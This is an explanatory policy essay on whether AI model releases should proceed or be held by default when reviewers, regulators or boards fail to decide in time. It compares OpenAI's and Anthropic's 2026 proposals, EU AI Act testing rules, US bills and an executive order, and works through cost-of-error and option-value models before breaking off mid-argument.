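# Should AI deployment proceed or be held by default when overseers fail to act?

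## What it means for an overseer not to act

A growing number of laws, proposals and company policies require someone to review an advanced AI model before its release. The reviewer may be a government agency, a committee of a company's board or a single safety officer. Reviewers are sometimes ill, divided or short of staff, so these rules also need to specify what happens if no decision has been made by the deadline.

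Suppose a developer submits a new model to a government evaluator that has 60 days to test it. The evaluator has few engineers, and they are still busy with another company's model when the deadline passes, so nobody has determined whether the new model is safe. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a US federal law, would let the developer deploy without penalty if the evaluator misses its deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints". Another law could make the developer wait until the evaluator has finished.

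A rule's default outcome is what happens when no decision arrives. Releases proceed by default if they may go ahead unless overseers stop them in time, and are held by default if they must wait until overseers approve.

### What counts as a release

A release is any step that makes a model available to a wider group than before. Launch day is usually only one of several such steps, and the developer can reverse some more fully than others.

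Internal use comes first. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available only inside the organisation that built it, once the system does real work and is no longer merely under development. Staff often use versions with fewer safeguards than customers get, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. Such a system may be able to change the company's code or start training runs. The company can switch the system off at any time, but that won't remove the code the system wrote or the models it helped to train.

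A review with a start and an end is also hard to apply to internal use. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems tend to change continuously, without the numbered versions that customers expect, and that outsiders get no signals about them, such as user reports or press coverage. An outside overseer may therefore never learn that there was a decision to make.

In a limited preview, the developer opens the model to outsiders it has chosen, such as security researchers or a few large customers, and it knows who they are and can end their access. With general access, anyone who signs up can use the model through an app or a programming interface. The model still runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can withdraw it, but doing so disrupts customers who depend on the model and does not undo harm already done.

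Downloadable weights are a different case because the developer cannot recall them once they are released. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, and anyone with a copy can run it, alter it and pass it on. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal of the same title, notes that the developer also cannot observe safety incidents once the weights are out. If a missed deadline lets a model into a small preview, the developer can therefore mostly correct the mistake the following week, whereas the mistake is permanent if the missed deadline leads to a release of weights.

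### Who the overseers are

An overseer is a person or body whose decision a release is supposed to await. The overseer's recorded decision to let the release go ahead is a sign-off. For advanced AI the candidates are these:

- Company officers, such as a chief executive or a head of safety, know the model best and can decide quickly.
- Board committees are small groups of directors who can check or overrule the officers.
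- Government evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and report what they find, often without any power to forbid a release.
- Regulators have legal powers over companies, which may include fines, orders and, under some laws, approval in advance.
- Courts usually enter after somebody else has decided, or failed to, and can set a decision aside or order a halt.

Many bodies, such as California's Office of Emergency Services, monitor AI companies without being overseers in this sense. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), developers must send the office reports of critical safety incidents, and large developers must also send it regular summaries of the risks from internal use. No release waits for the office's reply, so its silence has no effect on deployment. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal is a borderline case. A release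 would have to wait for its tests, up to the deadline, but the evaluator could only recommend changes, not block the model.

### Ways of failing to act

An overseer fails to act when it has not made a valid decision by the time one was due. These failures look alike to the developer, who receives no answer, but they have different causes and remedies.

The plainest case of an overseer not acting is a missed deadline, where a competent evaluator is at work but needs more time. According to Kodama and Chen, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model before release. If the model behaves strangely on day eighteen, twenty days may not be enough. An overseer who gets an extension that the rules allow has not yet failed to act, because the deadline has moved.

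An evaluator without staff or computing power is a worse case, because anyone can predict before the review starts that it will miss the deadline. The US government's AI testing centre, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has lost staff and receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Khan expects people to be scarcer than machines even on a budget of about $100 million, the figure implied by one draft bill in Congress. Testing a model takes far less computing than training one, but the experts who can do it command industry salaries. A longer deadline helps such an evaluator only if it has staff to do the testing.

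Sometimes the overseer's post is vacant. The same US centre hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has since also served as acting director, ABC News reported in November. Whether such a vacancy stops decisions depends on whether an acting head has the authority to sign them. On a commission with several seats, the remaining members can often carry on. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity rates in the United States, had all five seats filled only 46% of the time between January 2009 and April 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC)*. But it has more than once had too few members to do business, most recently in 2017.

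Absence is a milder problem than vacancy. A member may be ill or travelling, or may have stepped aside because of a conflict of interest. A deputy or a video call may solve the problem in a day, whereas filling a vacancy can take months. But if a board committee needs all three of its members present, one absence stops it from acting that day, just as a vacancy would.

An overseer can fail to act because its members' votes are tied, even though each member has decided. FERC is again the clearest example, because four sitting members can split evenly. In July 2021 PJM, which runs an electricity grid serving about fifty million consumers, filed new rules for the auctions in which it buys future generating capacity. FERC had 60 days to accept or reject them. Its four commissioners split two to two, and the rules took effect by operation of law when the 60 days ran out, as the Third Circuit,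 a US federal appeals court, later recounted. Ties like this can happen without an unusual dispute. By the Congressional Research Service's count, the commission was evenly divided between the political parties 29% of the time.

The last kind of inaction is deliberate silence, where the overseer has the time, members and evidence it needs to decide but lets the deadline pass anyway. An official may not want to have approved a model that later does harm, but may not want to be the one who stopped it either. Silence may also produce the result the official wants. NATO governments use silence this way openly when they adopt a text by letting the deadline for objections pass. In other settings, outsiders will struggle to tell whether an overseer stayed silent on purpose or was overworked, since there is no record of a decision in either case.

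A refusal differs from all of these because it is a valid decision against the release. It normally comes with reasons, which the developer can answer by fixing the model or appealing. When an overseer is silent, the developer has no stated problem to fix, and people who fear the model have no decision to challenge.

The distinction determined whether a court could review an earlier tie at FERC. The rate change at issue took effect after four commissioners deadlocked over it, and opponents went to court. The judges held that a deadlock was not collective action by the commission, so there was no order for them to review, although they said the legal view behind the votes in favour "seems questionable at best", as quoted by Public Citizen, the advocacy group that brought the case.

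Congress amended the law in 2018. The Third Circuit explains that when the 60 days now expire because the commissioners split two to two or lack a quorum, the law treats their failure to decide as an order accepting the change, and each commissioner must put a written explanation on the record. The court used those explanations to review the 2021 auction rules, which it upheld. The amendment kept the default outcome but gave inaction some features of a decision, namely written reasons and a route to appeal.

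### The four settings of a sign-off rule

Any sign-off rule can be described by four settings, whether or not its drafters thought about all of them.

Outside AI, lawyers have long dealt with the question of what happens by default when an authority does not respond. A questionnaire by ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, distinguishes two models. In the positive model, also known as deemed approval, silence counts as a grant, and in the negative model it counts as a refusal. Most legal systems use both, and a single statute can too. Under the US Federal Power Act, a rate change takes effect after 60 days if the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission does not act, but a request to reconsider one of its orders fails if the commission does not respond within 30 days.

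An overseer's silence can also count as neither approval nor refusal. *Silence of the EU Authorities* (Eliantonio, 2020) describes an example in the EU's founding treaties, which let a person take an institution to court for failing to act. For an AI release that needs prior approval, this amounts to a hold that the developer can go to court to end. A deemed refusal also holds the model back, but it closes the application and gives the developer a decision to appeal.

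The review clock is the period in which overseers are meant to decide. Its starting point matters as well as its length. Sixty days from the first email gives an evaluator much less time to review than sixty days from when they have a working copy of the model and all the test results. If a rule sets no clock, overseers can never overrun it, and a developer whose deployment is held by default can wait indefinitely.

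A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. The approval threshold is the number or share of votes needed to approve. FERC has a quorum of three and approves by a majority of the members present. A rule may also include a minority veto, which lets fewer than half of the members, sometimes only one, block a release.

These settings matter because an overseer can release an unsafe model (a false release) or hold back a safe one (a false hold). Better testing is the remedy when an overseer makes either error by deciding badly. When the overseer does not decide, the default determines which error is possible.

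In a hypothetical review of a hundred models, ten are unsafe, and the overseer gives no answer on twenty. If those twenty are a fair sample, proceeding by default releases two unsafe models, while holding by default holds back eighteen safe ones. Which outcome is worse depends on how much harm each kind of error does, not just on how many there are. The twenty may well not be a fair sample, because reviews probably overrun more often when the tests have turned up something odd. In that case, more than two of them would be unsafe.

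Changing one setting changes how the others work. If overseers have half as long to respond, more cases go unanswered, so more models are released untested under proceed by default and more are left waiting under hold by default. Cutting the evaluator's budget has the same effects. Khan makes this point about OpenAI's proposal, where the requirement "binds least when capacity is thinnest". With the opposite default, an underfunded evaluator would delay every developer in the queue, including the careful ones.

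A quorum requirement can let a minority secure the default outcome by staying away. If a five-member body raises its quorum from three to four, three members can no longer decide by themselves, and any two can prevent a decision by not attending. If releases proceed by default, two members who favour a release can use this to secure it, even if the other three would have voted it down. If the default is a hold, two members who oppose a release can block it in the same way.

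The default also determines which side needs a majority. In 2021 FERC's commissioners split two to two on PJM's new auction rules, which took effect because rejecting them required three votes. If the default had been to hold, the supporters would have needed the third vote, and the old rules would have stayed. FERC had adopted those old rules in December 2019 by two votes to one. Two members of a commission designed for five therefore prevailed both times, in 2019 because only three voted and in 2021 because the default favored them.

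The strength of a veto depends just as much on what happens when its holder does not act. A safety officer who has ten days to block any release loses that power by being on leave for all ten, if the model is then released by default. If the rule instead requires the officer's signature, the same absence stops the launch.

The default can also be something other than a yes or no. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could trigger a time-limited extension instead of automatic approval. The release would wait during the extension, as it would under a hold, and the drafters would still have to specify what happens if the evaluator misses the second deadline too.

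## The default outcome in AI laws and proposals

Few AI laws or proposals have a clause labelled "default outcome", so readers usually have to infer the default from several provisions. It helps to ask of each text whether a developer that has done everything the rule requires may release its model if the overseer has done nothing.

A rule lets deployment proceed by default if the developer may lawfully release the system when the overseer fails to act, even if the developer must first wait for a review period to end. A rule holds deployment by default if release is unlawful until an overseer approves it.

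Many rules forbid a release when the developer has skipped a step, such as handing over documents. The developer can satisfy such a rule without any official reaching a decision, so the rule does not hold the release by default when overseers fail to act. The question therefore assumes that the developer has complied.

Even when the law allows deployment, a developer may wait for an approval that no law requires, as OpenAI did in June 2026.

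### OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026. The blueprint would give oversight to the government's testing centre, then known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would evaluate what the most capable models can do, how well their safeguards work and how much risk remains. It would have to finish within a period fixed by statute, but OpenAI doesn't specify how long. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings along with its own response.

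Under OpenAI's blueprint, deployment would proceed by default after a wait, since the developer could deploy once CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI would have no veto even if it finished on time, but a missed deadline would deprive the public of its findings and of the developer's required response to them. OpenAI proposes no duty to finish the evaluation after launch. CAISI also wouldn't have to explain the delay in writing, whereas commissioners at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission must explain themselves in writing when they deadlock.

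Khan complains that such a rule binds least when the evaluator is most overloaded. More broadly, Khan argues that without the power to withhold permission, CAISI would be a "well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement" (a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses). The developer would still have to disclose the findings before launch, and courts could hold it liable for severe harm afterwards. Khan thinks this is workable for most risks but weak for catastrophes, which damages cannot undo. If CAISI misses its deadline, the disclosure is lost too, leaving only liability, which OpenAI states as a general principle without a legal standard that a court could apply.

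OpenAI's proposal partly addresses the problem of missed deadlines by making the evaluation mandatory only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. If Congress kept to that order, missed deadlines should be rare at first. But CAISI has already lost staff, and its capacity could shrink again. Hiring more evaluators also wouldn't prevent every delay, because, as Khan points out, there is no accepted way to measure two of the risks OpenAI wants tested, loss of human control and AI systems improving themselves.

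A serious argument for OpenAI's side, which Khan grants, is that the design avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its release. If an agency can hold back a model by not answering, it can do so for bad reasons without having to state them.

However, OpenAI proposes the opposite default for the government's own computers. Federal agencies would have to keep frontier systems off their machines unless the systems had gone through a recognised safety evaluation. A model that reached the public because CAISI was too busy to test it would stay off federal devices until CAISI or another recognised evaluator had done so.

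Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. It also lacks any step at which an official must approve a model. Developers would test their own models for catastrophic risks, publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator to review it. Anthropic then sets out ways in which a government agency might block or deter unsafe models. In one of them, the agency reads these documents and may act if it finds any of four violations:

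- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or independent evaluation.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with safeguards.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore attach opposite consequences to a rushed evaluation. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer may launch if the evaluator runs out of time. Under Anthropic's, a developer risks enforcement if the evaluator had too little time, so it has a reason to provide access early. The difference is easier to defend because the evaluator in Anthropic's plan works by arrangement with the developer, who can give it more time, while developers have no control over the budget of CAISI, the evaluator in OpenAI's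 plan.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer had corrected the violation and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. But if the agency does not act, deployment proceeds by default under the framework, for compliant developers and, in practice, for non-compliant ones. The independent review does not delay a launch either, since it follows the risk reports and a developer could release a new model between two of them.

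Khan, describing the framework together with an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares Anthropic's approach, under which a government could block or reverse deployments that fail testing, to testing by the Federal Aviation Administration. The comparison only partly fits the framework itself, because an aircraft maker needs the aviation agency's certificate before a new type can enter service, whereas the agency in Anthropic's framework would have to find a violation before it could act.

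Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency, one of which is to make it go to court for any remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could impose temporary restrictions, called provisional remedies, before a judge ruled. These would end after a set period unless a court upheld them, so deployment would resume by default if the court did not act in time. Anthropic does not suggest a length for this period, but if it were three weeks and the court needed four, the model would return to use without any ruling on whether it was dangerous. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, also relies on orders that expire.

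Anthropic presents the remedies and restraints as options to choose from and combine, not as a finished bill, and suggests that governments could begin with a lighter version. A legislature could adopt only the fines and still claim to have followed the framework.

### Thirty days of silence in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act already provides for deemed approval, in which a regulator's silence counts as consent, for a limited purpose. Article 60 governs real-world tests of high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. High-risk is a legal category that includes certain systems for law enforcement and border control. A company that wants to run such a test must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, and get its approval.

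Under paragraph 4(b), the plan counts as approved if the authority has not answered within 30 days. But where national law does not provide for tacit (deemed) approval, the test still needs an authorisation. A company that files the same plan in two member states and gets no answer from either may therefore be free to start in one but have to wait in the other. The article leaves the default to each country's administrative law, where ACA-Europe found both approaches in common use.

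Other conditions limit what can go wrong when an authority doesn't respond. A test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six by notifying the authority and explaining why, without waiting for a reply. Participants must give informed consent, except in some law enforcement tests, and may withdraw and ask the company to delete their data at any time. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs, must report serious incidents, and must have a procedure for recalling the system quickly. Authorities can inspect without warning, so one that missed the 30-day deadline can still investigate the test after the deadline. The approval does not allow the company to sell the system. Among types of AI release, such a test is closest to a limited preview.

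The EU amended these rules in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* lists 2 August as the date from which the new testing provisions apply. The amendment keeps the 30-day clause but extends the article containing it to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Section A of Annex I, so more tests can start when an authority does not respond.

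The rule is different for products listed in Section B, which include motor vehicles and railways. The new Article 60a allows member states to permit real-world tests of AI in these products, but only under a test plan that the company and the authority have agreed on. The test therefore cannot start if the authority does not reply, and the article sets no deadline for a reply.

Article 60a imports many of the older article's conditions by reference, but it omits the 30-day clause and the condition that outputs must be reversible. Whatever the drafters' reasons, the two omissions make sense together. Unlike a hiring recommendation, which can be ignored, a collision cannot be reversed, so a test that might cause one is a poor candidate for approval by silence.

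### Two bills in the US Senate

The *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a bill introduced by U.S. Senator Ted Cruz, contains the most explicit clause on official silence of any American text covered here, but it deals with waiving rules, not approving models. A company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to suspend federal regulations that impede an AI product. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to four times.

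The process has several steps:

1. The office's director forwards the application to the agency responsible for the regulation within 14 days.
2. The agency's head has 90 days to grant or deny it, and may request one extension of 30 days.
3. If no decision arrives, the director must presume that the agency does not object, and may proceed with the application.
4. A waiver takes effect only once the company has a written agreement with both the director and the agency's head.

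The presumption can arise 134 days after a company submits a complete application, if everyone uses the full time. It gets the application past the agency's review but does not produce a waiver, because the agency's head still has to sign the agreement. An official who ignored the application might ignore the agreement too. The company could challenge the director in court for failing to provide an agreement, but the bill has no similar provision for challenging an agency head who fails to sign it.

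An agency's silence would also weaken any resulting agreement, whose terms are supposed to address the risks the agency described when it recorded its decision. An agency that misses the deadline leaves no such record, so the agreement would have no official list of risks to address. An agency too busy to respond would therefore lose its say on the conditions as well as on the waiver.

Under the bill, a company may also ask to suspend licensing and authorisation requirements, which hold deployment by default. An agency that failed to answer such a request in time could help to remove its own power to make the company wait.

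The other bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), looks much stricter. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. Senate. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers would have to participate and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and model weights.

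The bill would bar anyone from deploying a covered system without meeting those two duties, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. It defines deployment as providing access outside the developer's custody, including by open-source release, so the ban would not cover internal use.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the bill as forcing developers to submit models for government testing before they reach the market. The bill does require submission, but it sets no pass mark or deadline for the tests and includes no step at which the department approves a model. The department gives the developer a report on the risks and sends Congress recommendations for future regulation. A developer that has joined the programme and answered every request could deploy even if the testers had not started. On this reading, the bill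 lets deployment proceed by default, despite its ban.

The bill does not define participation, so the department might instead argue that a developer has not participated until the tests are over. Any unfinished test would then block the release, with no time limit on the delay.

The department would also have 90 days after enactment to create the programme, but the ban has no later starting date. Read literally, the ban would stop every covered deployment until the programme existed, and a department that ran late would prolong the stoppage. A court might well reject that reading, but Congress could settle both points with a sentence each.

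### A voluntary order and a launch that waited

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on the day OpenAI published its blueprint. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would determine which models qualified, with the help of classified tests.

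The 30 days limit early access and are not a deadline for a decision, because the order gives officials no decision to make about the release. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The order has no provision for a government that needs more than 30 days and, as written, does not need one, because the developer may release the model at any point.

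Ten days later the Commerce Department used another power to order Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, citing national security. Anthropic then shut both models off for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). On 30 June the company announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and it restored Fable 5 worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

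The export-control order was a decision rather than a failure to act. It is compatible with proceeding by default, because the models were available until officials stopped them. But it showed other developers what could happen to a model that the government had not cleared.

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in place, but it launched a limited preview instead. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says the government had asked the company to begin with a small group of trusted partners, whose participation OpenAI had shared with officials. It also says OpenAI did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI presented the preview as a short-term step while the executive order's framework was unfinished.

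The general launch did not go ahead until the administration approved it. OpenAI received that approval on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. For those twelve days, the order left OpenAI free to release the model, but in practice the model stayed in preview while the administration had not answered. This amounted to a hold by default, and it lacked what a statute could have supplied, such as a review clock or a route to appeal.

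The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has built a licensing system without authority from Congress. It sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. Its article is openly hostile to the administration but concedes that the measures against Mythos may have been legitimate. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly describes a soft compliance system in which companies have no real room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. Her comments appear in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高 [Gao], 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

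The evidence for a general practice is still limited to two cases within a month, both from before the framework existed. OpenAI's announcement mentions a request but no threat, so the link to Anthropic's treatment is an inference, though the dates make it plausible. Accounts also differ on how much control officials had. Gao reports that officials approved access to the preview partner by partner, while OpenAI said only that it had told them which partners were participating.

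### What is known of the August framework

The framework might have replaced these improvised arrangements with a rule that developers and the public could read. On 3 August the White House said the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, went to the White House to review it.

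Gao gives the fullest account of that meeting. The framework allows up to 30 days for review and applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. Officials showed the details only to the companies that attended. Participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, so the text may not have been final.

Nobody outside that circle can tell what happens if the 30 days pass without an answer. If the developer may then launch, the framework resembles OpenAI's blueprint with a known time limit. If the developer is expected to wait, the United States has a hold by default that neither the public nor Congress can inspect. The preview of GPT-5.6 makes the second possibility plausible, despite the executive order's disclaimer.

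It is also unclear whose answer a developer would be waiting for. Gao reports that the White House had not put a single department or official in charge, and that the national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were leading the work together. If two of them are content and the third has not replied, the developer cannot know whether it has an approval or an unanswered request without a published rule on who signs.

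*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption for open models. The exemption is odd, because downloadable weights are the one kind of release that a developer cannot recall. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia say that open models increase competition and strengthen cyber defence, but even if they are right, a mistaken release would be no easier to undo. According to Gao, officials said the exemption applied for the time being.

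The framework's secrecy has drawn objections. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask what standards it used to evaluate models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for publication, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview of the text. CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Center for American Progress article, found the same a month later and listed basic matters that remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

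No American law or proposal whose wording is public clearly holds back a frontier model because an official has failed to respond. The clearest legal holds are European and apply to tests of particular systems. The table covers only cases where the developer has met its own obligations.

| Text or case | Status | Who must act, and by when | What happens if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Company proposal | Federal evaluator, within a period that Congress would set | The developer may deploy without penalty |
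| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal with options | Agency, no deadline; a court, within a set period, if provisional remedies are in place | The release goes ahead; provisional remedies end |
| EU AI Act, Article 60 | Law, widened in 2026 | National authority, 30 days | The test may start, unless national law has no tacit approval |
| European Union, Article 60a | Law, optional for member states | National authority, no EU deadline | The test waits for an agreed plan |
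| U.S. Senate, SANDBOX Act | Bill | Agency head, 90 days plus one 30-day extension | The director presumes no objection, but a waiver still needs a written agreement |
| U.S. Senate, Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | Department of Energy, no deadline for tests | The developer may deploy, on the most natural reading |
| White House, Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | No decision required; early access lasts up to 30 days | The developer may release |
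| GPT-5.6 preview | Practice, June to July 2026 | Federal officials, no known deadline | OpenAI kept the model in limited preview |
| August framework | Unpublished | Lead official unclear; window of up to 30 days | Unknown |

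## The argument from the costs of error

Whether a release should go ahead when overseers fail to act depends on what each default costs when it gets a case wrong. The case for holding by default has four premises:

- Some unreviewed models are dangerous.
- Releasing one would do far more harm than delaying a safe one.
- Nobody could undo most of that harm afterwards.
- Overseers would use the extra time to find the danger.

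The case for proceeding by default has four of its own:

- Most models are safe, and overseers who had seen something alarming would have spoken up.
- Developers can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.
- Some harms become visible only once people use a model.
- Delay costs people the benefits of a model while competitors carry on.

All eight statements can be true at once, because the two sides mostly disagree about amounts.

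### Weighing a false release against a false hold

Let u be the chance that an unreviewed model is unsafe and H the harm if the developer releases it. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the share of that harm a recall avoids, and D the cost of holding back a safe model. Proceeding by default then costs u(1 − ρ)H on average, and holding by default costs (1 − u)D. Holding is better when

u(1 − ρ)H > (1 − u)D

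Suppose, using invented figures, that one unreviewed model in fifty is unsafe (u = 2%), an unsafe release does $50 billion of harm, and holding a safe model costs $200 million. If a recall avoids none of the harm (ρ = 0), proceeding costs $1 billion on average and holding costs $196 million, so holding is better. If a recall avoids 90% of the harm (ρ = 0.9), the average cost of proceeding falls to $100 million, and proceeding is better.

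With these figures, proceeding is the better default only when a recall would avoid more than about 80% of the harm. Downloadable weights fall far below that threshold because the developer cannot recall them, while a preview for a dozen known customers may be above it. A single default for every kind of release would therefore be wrong for some of them.

Detecting harm quickly matters as much as being able to withdraw a model. A developer may be able to shut a model down within minutes, but that achieves little if a criminal used it to steal a hospital's records a month earlier.

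The inequality also assumes that overseers will find the danger before a hold ends. If they would catch only 15% of unsafe models, holding would cost $196 million and avoid only $150 million of expected harm, even with ρ = 0. This is a weakness in the case for holding because evaluators have no accepted test for some of the worst risks, such as loss of human control. For those risks, a hold helps only if the tests improve while it lasts.

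### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

Economists give a more general reason to wait before taking an irreversible step. It goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*). Fisher later restated the model in its simplest form (1997, *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*). In this model, an owner can develop a piece of land now, or preserve it and decide again later. Development is permanent. Its future benefits are uncertain, but the owner will know them by the second decision.

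An owner who develops land now can't reverse the decision, whereas one who waits can choose the better course after learning more. Suppose B(1, θ) is the later benefit of developed land and B(0, θ) is that of preserved land, where θ is what the owner does not yet know. An owner who waits and learns θ can expect E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}], the average of the better result for each θ, whereas one who must choose without learning θ can expect only max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}, the better of the two averages. The first amount is never smaller than the second, and the difference is the option value of waiting. The argument doesn't require the owner to dislike risk.

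With the same invented figures, counting the value of waiting can reverse the result of an ordinary cost-benefit test. Suppose that releasing a model's weights is worth $2 billion if the model is safe, or $1.8 billion after a delay. Releasing now has a 98% chance of gaining $2 billion and a 2% chance of losing $50 billion, so it is worth $960 million on average. A cost-benefit test that only compared releasing now with never releasing would approve the release. But if overseers can find out for certain during the delay whether the model is safe, and release it only if it is, waiting is worth $1.764 billion on average.

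If the overseers learn nothing and the developer releases the model anyway, waiting is worth $764 million, less than releasing at once. All of the gain from waiting therefore comes from what the overseers find out. Fisher makes the same point about land, where postponing gains nothing without learning.

The reason an overseer misses a deadline therefore matters. A hold is easy to justify when testers need two more weeks to finish. It is harder to justify when the evaluator has no staff, because the developer bears the losses from the delay and nobody learns anything until someone hires testers.

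Waiting can also cause permanent losses. The OECD points out in its account of option value that policy costs can be irreversible too, for example when a firm has bought equipment with only one use. A data centre can usually run another model, but the loss is permanent when a patient dies before a useful medical model is released.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to AI. In their model, a new technology makes many sectors of the economy more productive, but it may also prove to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it could not then switch back. A sector should adopt the technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. As time passes without a disaster, people grow more confident that the technology is safe, so adoption should start slowly and speed up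 later.

They also find that when potential damage is large, faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. A more capable system does more damage when people misuse it, and a short delay matters little when most of the gains are far in the future. This counts against a common argument for proceeding by default, which is that very promising models are the ones we should be least willing to delay.

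### Harms that appear only in use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how few sectors adopt the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) challenges that assumption. Laboratory tests can find direct effects, but a new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still change how people behave once it is widely used. Overseers would learn nothing about such effects during a hold, so it would delay their discovery.

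Gans's model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance that the harm comes to light in the first period equals the rate of adoption, x. A regulator who starts with a probability μ of harm and then sees none should lower it to

μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + (1 − μ)]

If μ is 30% and half of the possible users adopt, a quiet first period lowers the probability to about 18%. If nobody adopts, it stays at 30%.

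If the regulator can reverse adoption, a release may be justified even when it has an expected loss at first. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and does damage of 5 in each period if the technology is harmful. With a 30% chance of harm, the first period has an expected loss of 0.5. The regulator then knows whether the technology is harmful and continues only if it is safe, which is worth an expected 0.7 in the second period. If the regulator cares almost as much about the second period as the first, the release is worthwhile overall.

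The results change when nobody can reverse adoption. A regulator who expects the benefits to exceed the harm should be more cautious than if they had no prospect of learning more, because a wide release might make the damage permanent. A regulator who expects more harm than benefit may still want a little adoption, just to learn from it.

Gans has the best argument for proceeding by default, but it is weaker when a system is released because an evaluator missed a deadline. The regulator in his model watches the first period and acts on what it sees, whereas an evaluator without the staff to test an AI system may not have the staff to monitor it either. If the system's weights can be downloaded, even the developer may not see the harm. Gans also writes mainly about harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and notes that fears of catastrophe mostly concern more advanced systems.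 Learning from experience is a poor strategy for a harm so severe that society must avoid it even once.

A small release can supply some of the evidence at less risk than a full one. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how companies adopt AI. In its model, a company can leave the later decision open by either waiting or running a pilot, but only with a pilot does it learn how the technology works in its own organisation. The costs in the model fall on the company itself, so the paper does not settle what to do about risks to other people, but similar reasoning supports releasing AI models in stages.

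### What an overseer's silence reveals

Once a deadline has passed, a developer may argue that its model is probably safe because overseers had two months with it and raised no concerns. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, whether this is right depends on how often overseers stay silent about safe models and how often they stay silent about unsafe ones.

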